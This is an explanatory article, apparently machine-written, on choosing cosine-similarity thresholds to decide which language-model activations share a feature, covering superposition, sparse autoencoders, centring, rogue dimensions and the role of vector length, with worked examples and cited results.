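# Cosine-similarity thresholds for deciding which samples share a feature in a language model

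## Activations, features and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, use it to decide whether inputs to a language model have a feature in common. They compare the vectors that the model computes for those inputs and count the feature as shared when the similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

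Suppose a researcher has a vector that represents "text about dates" and a corpus of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). She lists every token whose activation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the vector and gets 120 tokens, nearly all from phrases like "14 March 1998". When she lowers the threshold to 0.2, she gets 900. The longer list includes other date expressions, such as "next Tuesday" and "the late nineties", but also unrelated version numbers, prices and football scores. These figures are invented, but researchers commonly face this problem, and nothing in the model determines which threshold is right.

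### Activations and feature directions

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of blocks, or layers. Some models have 30 blocks or fewer and others have 80 or more, according to the background section of *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). Each block produces one vector per token, called the token's activation at that layer, which typically has several thousand coordinates. The activation depends on the token and those before it, but not on later ones, so in "May 5" the activation for "May" does not depend on the 5. Researchers often collect activations from the residual stream, the running vector that passes through the whole stack as each block adds its output to it.

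The layer has to be chosen before the threshold, because a feature's strength can vary from layer to layer. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked two features in the small model Pythia-160m. A feature for temporal expressions grew stronger with depth and peaked in the later layers, while a feature for visual media terms was strong early and then faded.

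A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis: each feature has a direction, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, states it in a form equivalent to

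$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

where $x$ is the activation, $d_j$ the direction of feature $j$ (here a unit vector) and $f_j$ the strength of that feature in this sample. Dates happen to be an awkward case. The survey cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found days, months and years arranged in circles within two-dimensional subspaces. No single direction covers a circle: it will match some months and point away from others. Whether the circles are features in their own right or a by-product of many correlated one-dimensional features is still in dispute.

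A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Superposition is the situation in which a network represents more features than that, so that some directions must overlap. Three features can share a plane, for instance, with their directions 120 degrees apart and a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. The price is interference. Measuring an activation along one feature's direction gives

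$$x \cdot d_i \approx f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i)$$

which is the strength of the feature itself plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. When few features are active at once the extra terms are mostly small. When many are active they can be ruinous: if all three features in the plane have equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, exactly as if none were present.

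Researchers have to estimate feature directions, and they can do so in several ways. One is to subtract the overall mean activation from the mean activation of texts that have the property. Another is to train a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each coordinate of the activation from labelled examples, and use the vector of weights as the feature direction. The two methods generally give different vectors, and so different cosine similarities. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights, which tests whether a property is encoded in a few coordinates or spread over all of them. Gurnee and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in the survey by Shi and colleagues, ran such probes for more than a hundred properties and found single neurons in middle layers that detect French text. Removing one of these neurons raised the loss (prediction error) by 8% in a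 model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so a probe can find a property in a neuron on which the model barely depends.

### The formula

The cosine similarity of an activation $x$ and a direction $v$ is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(x, v) = \frac{x \cdot v}{\|x\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). A threshold of 0.5 includes every vector within 60 degrees of $v$, and lowering it to 0.2 extends the range to about 78 degrees.

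Rearranging the cosine formula gives $x \cdot v = \|x\|\,\|v\|\cos(x, v)$, so the inner product depends on both alignment and length. An activation of length 10 with cosine 0.3 to a unit direction has an inner product of 3 with it, while an activation of length 4 with cosine 0.6 has an inner product of 2.4. The inner product ranks the first sample higher, and cosine ranks the second higher. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) argues that the cosine ranking is more trustworthy for most purposes, because transformers normalise away most of an activation's length before each computation.

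### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate directions without them, by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Each entry, or latent, has two vectors, an encoder vector $w_i$ and a decoder vector $d_i$, and the computation has two steps:

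$$z_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, takes the inner product with $w_i$ and adds the latent's bias $b_i$. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder adds up the decoder vectors of the active (nonzero) latents, weighted by their strengths $z_i$, to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping the number of active latents low. In Naihin and Stambler's main experiments, about 80 of the 65,536 latents are active on an average token.

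SAE designs differ in the rule for calling a latent active:

- ReLU: a latent is active whenever its score (the quantity inside $\sigma$) is above zero.
- TopK: the k latents with the highest scores on a given token are active, so a latent's fate depends on its competitors.
- JumpReLU: a latent is active when its score exceeds a threshold that training has fitted to that latent alone.

All these scores are inner products, not cosines. By the first equation, a ReLU latent with a negative bias is active when $\cos(x - b_{\text{dec}}, w_i) > -b_i / (\|w_i\|\,\|x - b_{\text{dec}}\|)$. This is a cosine threshold that decreases as $\|x - b_{\text{dec}}\|$ grows.

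Each latent has two vectors because detecting a feature and reconstructing it are different jobs when directions overlap. For example, if the date direction is (1, 0) and the numeral direction is (0.6, 0.8), an activation containing only the numeral feature has cosine similarity 0.6 to the date direction, so a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly count it as a date. The vector (0.8, −0.6) is a better detector because it is perpendicular to the numeral direction, so numerals score zero on it, while a pure date still scores 0.8. But it is a poor vector for reconstruction, since adding it to $\hat{x}$ would push the result off the date direction. With many more features than dimensions, no vector can be perpendicular to all the other features' directions, so the detector that training produces is a compromise.

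Measurements fit this account. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, and gave much the same explanation. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 on text embeddings, with closer agreement for latents that have no near neighbours in the dictionary, as expected if interference causes the gap. The gap varies by model and depth. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports layer averages of about 0.8 in publicly released SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers, and clearly lower values throughout Llama-3.1-8B.

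"Similarity to the latent" is ambiguous until the researcher names the vector. Decoder vectors are the usual choice for a feature direction, but they don't fully predict false alarms. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) derives the effect of feature $j$ on the score of latent $i$, which depends on $w_i \cdot d_j$. This product can change when $i$ and $j$ are swapped, so numerals may activate the date latent even if dates don't activate the numeral latent. The overlap between two decoder vectors can't show this difference because it is symmetric.

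### Three comparisons that use a cosine threshold

The formula accepts any two vectors, and researchers feed it three different pairings. A value of 0.5 means something different in each.

When a sample is compared with a direction, as in the dates example, one vector is an activation and the other represents a feature. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) gives every concept its own vector and its own calibrated threshold. If the sample is a whole text, its token scores must be combined into one, and the rule for combining them matters as much as the cutoff. Using only the last token's score may miss a date in the first line. Using the highest token score, as Rumbelow (2026) does in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives long texts more chances to pass.

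When one sample is compared with another, both vectors are activations. Rumbelow's method processes a stream of activations and compares each one with its nearest exemplar, an earlier activation that serves as the fixed centre of a group. If the distance is within a threshold, the activation joins that group; otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. A high similarity means that two samples are similar overall, for any reason. Two tokens that each have similarity 0.5 to the date direction, and share nothing else, have a similarity of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to each other. Two passages of French legal prose may well have a similarity above 0.5 even if neither contains a date.

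Rumbelow tested her groups on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, by comparing tokens with each group's exemplar and, separately, with the average of its members. The average is closer to a feature direction because averaging reduces what the members do not share. She measured AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In her best dictionary, the averages scored 0.937 and the exemplars 0.832. The averages also scored higher at the four other resolutions she tried, though at one of them by only 0.016.

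When cosine similarity compares two feature directions, neither vector belongs to a sample, so the comparison retrieves no texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares the decoder vectors of two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Some latents have a nearly identical counterpart in the other SAE, in one case with a cosine of 0.99, and others have no close counterpart. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) computes the similarity of every pair of vectors for 30 concepts and sets its threshold in the upper tail of the distribution. A pair therefore counts as similar if it is more similar than most pairs in the set, and a different set of concepts could change the threshold.

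Similar decoder directions are some evidence that two latents activate on the same samples. In the GPT-2 comparison, decoder similarity above 0.5 tracks the similarity of the latents' activations well, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. But *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how the inference from directions to samples can fail when researchers match a known target direction against a dictionary. The SAE may have a decoder vector that aligns with the target, while the paired encoder vector almost never produces an activation large enough for TopK to keep. The latent is then almost always inactive on the samples that contain the feature, despite the high cosine similarity.

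### Coverage, precision and interpretability

Two measures describe how good a retrieved set is. Precision is the share of retrieved samples that truly have the feature. Coverage, which the machine-learning literature usually calls recall, is the share of samples with the feature that the threshold retrieves. Say that 400 of the 10,000 tokens in the opening case really belong to dates:

| Threshold | Retrieved | Truly dates | Precision | Coverage |
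|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 114 | 95% | 28.5% |
| 0.2 | 900 | 360 | 40% | 90% |

Computing coverage requires labels for all 400, including the ones that no list contains. Researchers seldom have such labels for a feature that an SAE found by itself, so they often use an interpretability score instead, which measures how well a short description of a group predicts which unseen samples belong to it. In the standard procedure, one language model reads examples from the group and writes the description, and a second model uses it to predict where the latent will be active in new text. The score depends on the choice of test texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence and ask for hard negatives, which for dates would include those version numbers.

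Even a perfect score doesn't show that the group includes every sample with the feature, because the description is based only on the group. For example, a model that reads the 120 tokens above 0.5 might write "full calendar dates with day, month and year", which would predict membership very well. The description excludes "next Tuesday", but this wouldn't lower the score because "next Tuesday" is also outside the group.

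Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with similar shares of interpretable latents can differ in how well a single latent picks out a concept that people defined beforehand. Naihin and Stambler compared a standard SAE with one that scores latents almost purely by cosine similarity. A language-model judge rated 20.1% of latents interpretable in the standard SAE and 19.2% in the cosine-based one. But when a probe could use only the single best latent for a labelled concept (k = 1), accuracy was 66.7% with the standard SAE and 81.3% with the cosine-based one.

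Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested directly for missed cases. They showed a language model 15 texts on which a latent was active, had the model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the latent, so poor generated texts don't explain the misses.

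Most readable latents passed the test, and about 6% (82 of 1,347) failed. The test is lenient, though, because Tian and colleagues had already dropped latents that were too rare or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, and because the new texts imitate ones that had already activated the latent. For example, a date latent that responds only to dates like "14 March 1998" would be tested on ten more dates of that kind, and could get a perfect score without being tested on "next Tuesday".

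## Preparing activations before measuring similarity

Cosine similarities between raw activations can be misleading, because a large part of each activation may be the same for every input. Before setting a threshold, researchers decide which tokens to keep, subtract the average activation, check whether a few coordinates dominate the angle, and decide whether the length of the activation vectors should count. Each step changes the cosines, so a threshold chosen for raw activations doesn't apply to prepared ones.

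### Which tokens to keep

Most texts contain a few tokens whose activation vectors are far longer than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces this to individual coordinates with huge values. Across the tokens of a short text at one layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 coordinate values are massive. In Mixtral-8x7B, the massive values are in two coordinates and occur on the first token, on delimiters such as full stops, and on some words like "and" and "of". *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that activations on such tokens are hundreds or even thousands of times as large as those on other tokens.

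The first tokens of different texts have similar activations regardless of their meaning. In nearly all the models tested in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), whatever token comes first has massive values in the intermediate layers. Attention normally mixes in information from earlier tokens, but the first token has none to draw on, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text and pushes it in the same direction. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured a mean cosine above 0.99 between first tokens in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, against 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A date that opens a text could therefore have a higher cosine similarity with any other opening word than with a date in the next sentence.

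The simple remedy of dropping the first token of every text doesn't work for every model. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the massive values in Mistral-7B fall on the first full stop, unless the text begins with the special start-of-text token, in which case they fall on that token. It is safer to measure the lengths of the activations and drop the outliers before computing an average, because one activation a thousand times longer than usual can affect the average as much as a thousand ordinary ones.

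When samples are whole texts, their size can also distort the comparison, and texts may score as similar just because they are similar in size. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) averaged activations over all tokens of each program in a collection covering 11 programming languages. The programs solved a shared set of problems, but their mean size ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlation between a language's similarity to English problem descriptions and the mean size of its programs reached an absolute value of 0.96 at some layers. To control for size, Diera and colleagues then compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

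### Subtracting the mean

Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector $m$ and an individual part $e_i$ that is one third as long, and that all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. With $\|m\| = 3$ and $\|e_i\| = 1$, the cosine similarity of any two samples is

$$\cos(m + e_1,\; m + e_2) = \frac{m \cdot m}{\|m + e_1\|\,\|m + e_2\|} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.9$$

Samples that have nothing in common except the mean activation $m$ can still all be retrieved by a cosine threshold of 0.8. Centring subtracts $m$ from every sample, which reduces the cosine between them to 0, so the same threshold retrieves none.

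A common mean can instead lower the cosine between a sample and a feature direction. If the direction is perpendicular to $m$ and the sample's individual part points exactly along that direction, the cosine is 1 after centring but only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ before, so a threshold of 0.5 on raw activations would miss a perfect match.

Real activations can be anisotropic, meaning that they lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated tokens have a high cosine. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found an average cosine of roughly 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. In newer models, Diera and colleagues measured 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama, depending on the layer, and 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder. They also divided the length of the mean activation by the average length of the activations. When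 all activations have the same length, the square of this ratio is the average cosine of random pairs. The lowest ratio in CodeLlama was 0.85, and its square, 0.72, is close to the lowest measured cosine of 0.74.

Ethayarajh corrected for anisotropy in another way, by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs from each measured cosine. After this correction, a similarity of 0.95 no longer looks high if random words average 0.99. But subtracting a constant from every cosine is the same as raising the threshold by that constant, and it doesn't change the ranking of the samples. Centring can change the ranking because it changes the angles between activations.

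The choice of samples for the mean also matters, because centring removes what those samples share. If a feature with direction $d$ and strength $f$ is present in a fraction $p$ of them, it contributes $pf\,d$ to the mean. After centring, samples with the feature have a strength of $(1-p)f$ and samples without it have $-pf$. If 4% of the samples contain dates, centring has little effect on the date feature. In a collection of calendar entries, $p$ is close to 1, so centring removes most of the feature. It is therefore better to compute the mean from a broad corpus, even when comparing only a narrow set of texts.

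An SAE's encoder centres activations by subtracting the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. Naihin and Stambler initialise this offset to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers pull the geometric median much less than they pull the mean.

### Coordinates that dominate the angle

Centring would be enough if activations spread evenly around their mean, but they often don't. Embedding tables, the fixed vectors that a model stores for its vocabulary, come closer. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reviews work by Biś and colleagues, who found that these vectors are spread nearly uniformly in direction around their centre.

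Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, and coordinate $i$ contributes $x_i y_i / (\|x\|\,\|y\|)$. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models with 768 coordinates each. In two late layers of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

Centring removes a rogue dimension whose value is large but constant, but not one whose value also varies widely. For example, centred activations might have 1,000 ordinary coordinates of size about 1 and one rogue coordinate that is either +100 or −100. The squared length is then about 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000. The rogue coordinate contributes 0.91 to the cosine between two samples if its signs agree and −0.91 if they differ, while the other thousand coordinates together can change the cosine by at most 0.09.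 The average cosine of random pairs may still be close to zero, because the positive and negative values cancel, so a low average after centring doesn't rule out the problem. Each coordinate's share of the average squared length is a better check.

Timkey and van Schijndel removed the rogue dimensions and recomputed the cosine similarities. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities without the top coordinate explained only 5% of the variance in the original ones. In the last layer of GPT-2, the similarities without the top three coordinates explained 23%. But setting these dominant coordinates to zero in the last layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so the cosine depended mostly on coordinates that these models hardly used.

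Timkey and van Schijndel compared several remedies by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked best. It improved on raw cosine everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector helped in all layers of all models, though often by less. The results of a fourth method, removing the directions of greatest variance, depended heavily on how many were removed.

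Those models are old, and human word ratings are only a rough guide to whether two tokens share a feature, but more recent work supports the same conclusion. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, and centred the activations before every measurement. Their predictions of how representations change from layer to layer improved further when they excluded rogue dimensions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that measures based on ranks or absolute differences perform better than cosine on crowded embeddings, where a few coordinates can dominate.

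It makes sense to look for dominant coordinates first and standardise only if there are some, because standardising gives a coordinate that barely varies as much weight as any other and can amplify noise. After standardising, the researcher must also convert the feature direction to the new coordinates. If the direction is a difference between two mean activations, this means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. If it comes from the weights of a linear probe, it means multiplying instead.

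### Whether length should count

An inner product grows with length, so a token whose activation is long but almost perpendicular to the feature direction can score higher than one whose activation is shorter but better aligned. An activation of length 40 with a cosine of 0.15 (81 degrees) scores 6, while one of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 (60 degrees) scores 5.

The main argument for ignoring an activation's length is that the model normalises the activation before each computation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain. Doubling an activation's length therefore doesn't change the input to the next computation. Naihin and Stambler tested how much length affects the output of Qwen3-8B by swapping either the directions or the lengths of 500 random pairs of activations. Swapping directions changed the output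 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths, depending on the layer. In a second test, a random new direction had only 2.2 to 11.6 times the effect of rescaling the length by a factor between 0.5 and 5. Length can still matter because later layers add their outputs to the activation, and the same addition changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

Instead of fixing the role of length in advance, Naihin and Stambler let an SAE learn it. Their encoder gives latent $i$ the score

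$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_i, \qquad x_c = x - b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder vector and $b_i$ the latent's bias, as before, and training fits the scale $b$ and the exponent $a$. With $a = 0$ the score depends only on the cosine, and with $a = 1$ it is an inner product with a unit vector. For the two tokens above, leaving out scale and bias, an exponent of 0.26 gives scores of 0.39 and 0.91, so the better-aligned token wins. The longer token would win only if $a$ were above about 0.87.

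Naihin and Stambler trained a standard SAE and two cosine-based ones on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, changing only the encoder's score. When all latents shared one exponent $a$, it settled at 0.26. When each latent had its own exponent and scale, the exponents averaged 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. They conclude that direction is the useful signal. But training started from $a = 0$, and other starting values might have produced different exponents. At layer 27, the average was also still rising with more data, from 0.11 after 50 million tokens to 0.36 after 500 million.

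All three SAEs explained 77% of the variance in the activations. The difference showed up in single-latent probing, where, as mentioned earlier, accuracy rose from 0.667 to 0.813. That was with separate exponents; a shared exponent gave 0.808. The gain was very uneven across tasks, as these results from one training run show:

| Task | Standard | Shared exponent | Separate exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
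| Natural language | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Programming language | 0.515 | 0.700 | 0.813 |
| News topic | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.735 |
| Product category | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| Sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |

Most of the gain came from latents that only the cosine-based SAE had. Naihin and Stambler paired latents that were active on the same tokens and had similar decoder vectors, which left 55,789 of the standard SAE's latents unpaired. These latents had 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, compared with 57% for the cosine-based SAE's unpaired latents. When the probes could use only paired latents, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 percentage points to 2.0.

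The activations behind the standard SAE's unpaired latents had a mean length of 9,689, about 48 times the average for sampled tokens. Such lengths suggest that these activations come from the outlier tokens described earlier, and the training recipe lists no step that removes those tokens. Cosine scoring might therefore lose some of its advantage if both SAEs were trained with the outliers filtered out.

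Competition between tokens explains part of the effect. The SAEs in the main experiment used BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so tokens with long activations take places from the others. Letting each token keep its own highest scores removes this competition, and in shorter runs it reduced the gain from 11.8 points to about 7. The gain stayed near 14 points, however, when each token kept the scores with the largest absolute values.

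None of this was visible in the interpretability scores. About a fifth of the latents were interpretable in each of the three SAEs. Both kinds of SAE contain latents with simple descriptions, such as the word "you" and the adverb ending "-ly". An average over latents measures how readable they are individually, but not which concepts the dictionary has a latent for.

Naihin and Stambler changed the score an SAE uses without retraining it, which may be their most useful experiment for retrieving samples. Switching a standard SAE from its inner-product score to the cosine-based one raised its probing accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763, while the reverse switch lowered a cosine-trained SAE's accuracy from 0.766 to 0.698. They warn that the swap ruins the SAE as an autoencoder, since the standard SAE's explained variance fell from 0.709 to 0.599. But ranking samples doesn't require reconstruction,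 so someone who only wants to rank them could try cosine scoring on an existing SAE.

Keeping length may also be useful. The standard SAE did better on sentiment than the version with separate exponents, and Naihin and Stambler suggest that length carries relevant information there. This is weak evidence, because the version with a shared exponent did slightly better than both. The limits they found in other models are more serious, since the gain was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B and disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates.

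Pure cosine scoring, with no learned scale or exponent, collapsed in training. At layer 27, 97% of the latents became inactive and the SAE explained less than 1% of the variance. Cosines can't exceed 1, while activations at that layer have a length of about 400, so the decoder couldn't reconstruct them at the right length. A variant that used pure cosines but restored the original length after decoding trained well at layer 18 and reached a probing accuracy of 0.783. The collapse is therefore a reason to give the decoder the original length, but little evidence against using cosine to select samples.

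Cosine depends on everything else in the activation. If an activation contains only a date feature of strength 5, its cosine with the date direction is 1. Adding an unrelated, perpendicular feature of strength 12 increases the activation's length to 13, so the cosine falls to 5/13 ≈ 0.38, even though the inner product is still 5. Cosine therefore measures how much of the activation a feature accounts for, and a cosine threshold can miss a strong feature when other features make up most of the activation.

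### Alternatives to the Euclidean angle

So far we have assumed that the ordinary Euclidean angle is the right one to measure. Even under RMSNorm, this is not exactly the angle between the vectors the next layer receives, because RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. Naihin and Stambler propose multiplying the activations by these gains before taking the cosine, but leave this to future work.

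A model's predictions don't determine the angles between its activation vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model assigns token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's unembedding vector, a fixed output vector. The predictions depend only on the inner product of the two, so replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves them unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$. For example, two contexts with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Tripling the first coordinate of every context vector and dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 3 changes no prediction, but the two context vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

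In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. It uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) expresses it equivalently as a whitening step, $g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\gamma(y)$, followed by the ordinary inner product. Whitening rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. Standardisation is simpler. It equalises the variance of the coordinates but does not remove correlations between them.

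Activations need the opposite transformation. The rule for $A$ above multiplies the unembedding vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and the context vectors by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, so directions in which the unembedding vectors vary most have more influence on the angle between two contexts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats this transformation as one option for measuring activations and the ordinary Euclidean length as another. The argument applies directly only to the final vector, which the model multiplies by the unembedding vectors, so using the same matrix in a middle layer is an extrapolation.

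The evidence for the causal inner product is mixed. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether whitening with $\Sigma$ helps map one language's representations onto another's, in 17 models and four language pairs. The particular directions given by $\Sigma$ brought no measurable improvement in a randomised test that held the amounts of stretching fixed. This result might not carry over to retrieving samples, which is a different task, so researchers who use the causal inner product should compare it with ordinary cosine on labelled samples.

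## Which samples a threshold selects

A cosine threshold sets the share of an activation that must lie along the feature direction. To see this, split an activation $x$ into a part along the unit vector $v$ and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\|x\|^2 = (x \cdot v)^2 + \|r\|^2$, and so

$$\cos^2(x, v) = \frac{(x \cdot v)^2}{\|x\|^2} = 1 - \frac{\|r\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

The squared cosine is the share of the activation's squared length that lies along $v$. A threshold of 0.7 requires a share of at least 49%, 0.5 requires 25%, and 0.2 requires only 4%. In the dates example, a token that just passes the lower threshold of 0.2 has 96% of its activation's squared length in directions unrelated to dates.

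The squared cosine similarities between a sample's vector and a set of perpendicular feature directions add up to at most 1. A sample can therefore meet a threshold $\tau$ for at most $1/\tau^2$ perpendicular features. The limit is four features per sample at a threshold of 0.5 and one at any threshold above 0.71, however many properties the text has.

### How other active features lower the cosine

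Suppose a sample has $k$ active features, all with strength $f$ and with perpendicular directions. The activation's inner product with each direction is $f$ and its length is $f\sqrt{k}$, so its cosine with each direction is $1/\sqrt{k}$. If two such samples share exactly one feature, their inner product is $f^2$ and the product of their lengths is $kf^2$, so the cosine between them is $1/k$.

| Active features per sample | Cosine with each feature's direction | Cosine of two samples that share one feature |
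|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.0125 |

The last row uses the average number of active latents in Naihin and Stambler's SAEs, though real latents are neither equally strong nor perpendicular. A high threshold selects samples in which few other features are strongly active. At 0.5, a date passes if it occurs with at most three other features of the same strength, so a bare date in a list is more likely to pass than a date in a complicated sentence.

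When the features have unequal strengths, the squared cosine for feature $i$ is $f_i^2 / \sum_j f_j^2$. A feature that is twice as strong as each of 15 others has a cosine of 0.46, compared with 0.25 if all 16 were equally strong. A sample can pass a high threshold because the feature is strong or because the other features are few and weak, and the cosine doesn't distinguish between these cases.

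A sample's cosine with a feature also depends on how that feature's direction overlaps with those of other active features. Two equally strong features whose directions have cosine $c$ produce an activation with a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ to each of them. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and may have similar directions. If their cosine is 0.5, a text about Christmas in December scores 0.87 on the Christmas direction. If "July" and "Christmas" have a cosine of −0.2, a text about Christmas in July scores only 0.63. A threshold of 0.7 would select the usual combination and miss the unusual one, even though the Christmas feature is equally strong in both. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would include the July text, but also texts about December that never mention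 Christmas.

### Comparing two samples

When both vectors are activations, the cosine depends on how many features the samples share. If each sample has $k$ equally strong, perpendicular features and the two share $s$ of them, the cosine is $s/k$, so two samples with 16 features each must share eight to reach a threshold of 0.5. Demski, Ustun and colleagues (2014) use the same reasoning in *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* to explain why cosine works for word vectors that they build by adding random vectors, one for each feature of a word's contexts. They conclude that cosine measures the fraction of features two words share.

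Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira split the cosine between two vectors into contributions from separate axes to see which features the vectors share (*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, 2024). They rotated GloVe word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector of 300 coordinates, to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. Many of the new axes have a recognisable meaning. The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485, of which 0.296 comes from one axis whose top words include "infrared" and "sunlight". The next largest contribution, 0.030, comes from a chemistry axis.

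Rotating the axes doesn't change the total cosine similarity. With axes from principal component analysis, which orders directions by variance, the same 0.485 is the sum of many small contributions, the largest being 0.024. A single shared feature and a broad resemblance can therefore produce the same cosine, and telling them apart requires a good choice of axes.

### What chance alone produces

Even unrelated vectors rarely have a cosine of exactly zero. If we choose coordinates so that the first axis points along $v$, the cosine between $v$ and a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The standard deviation is 0.021 in 2,304 dimensions,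 the width of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.016 in 4,096, the width of Qwen3-8B.

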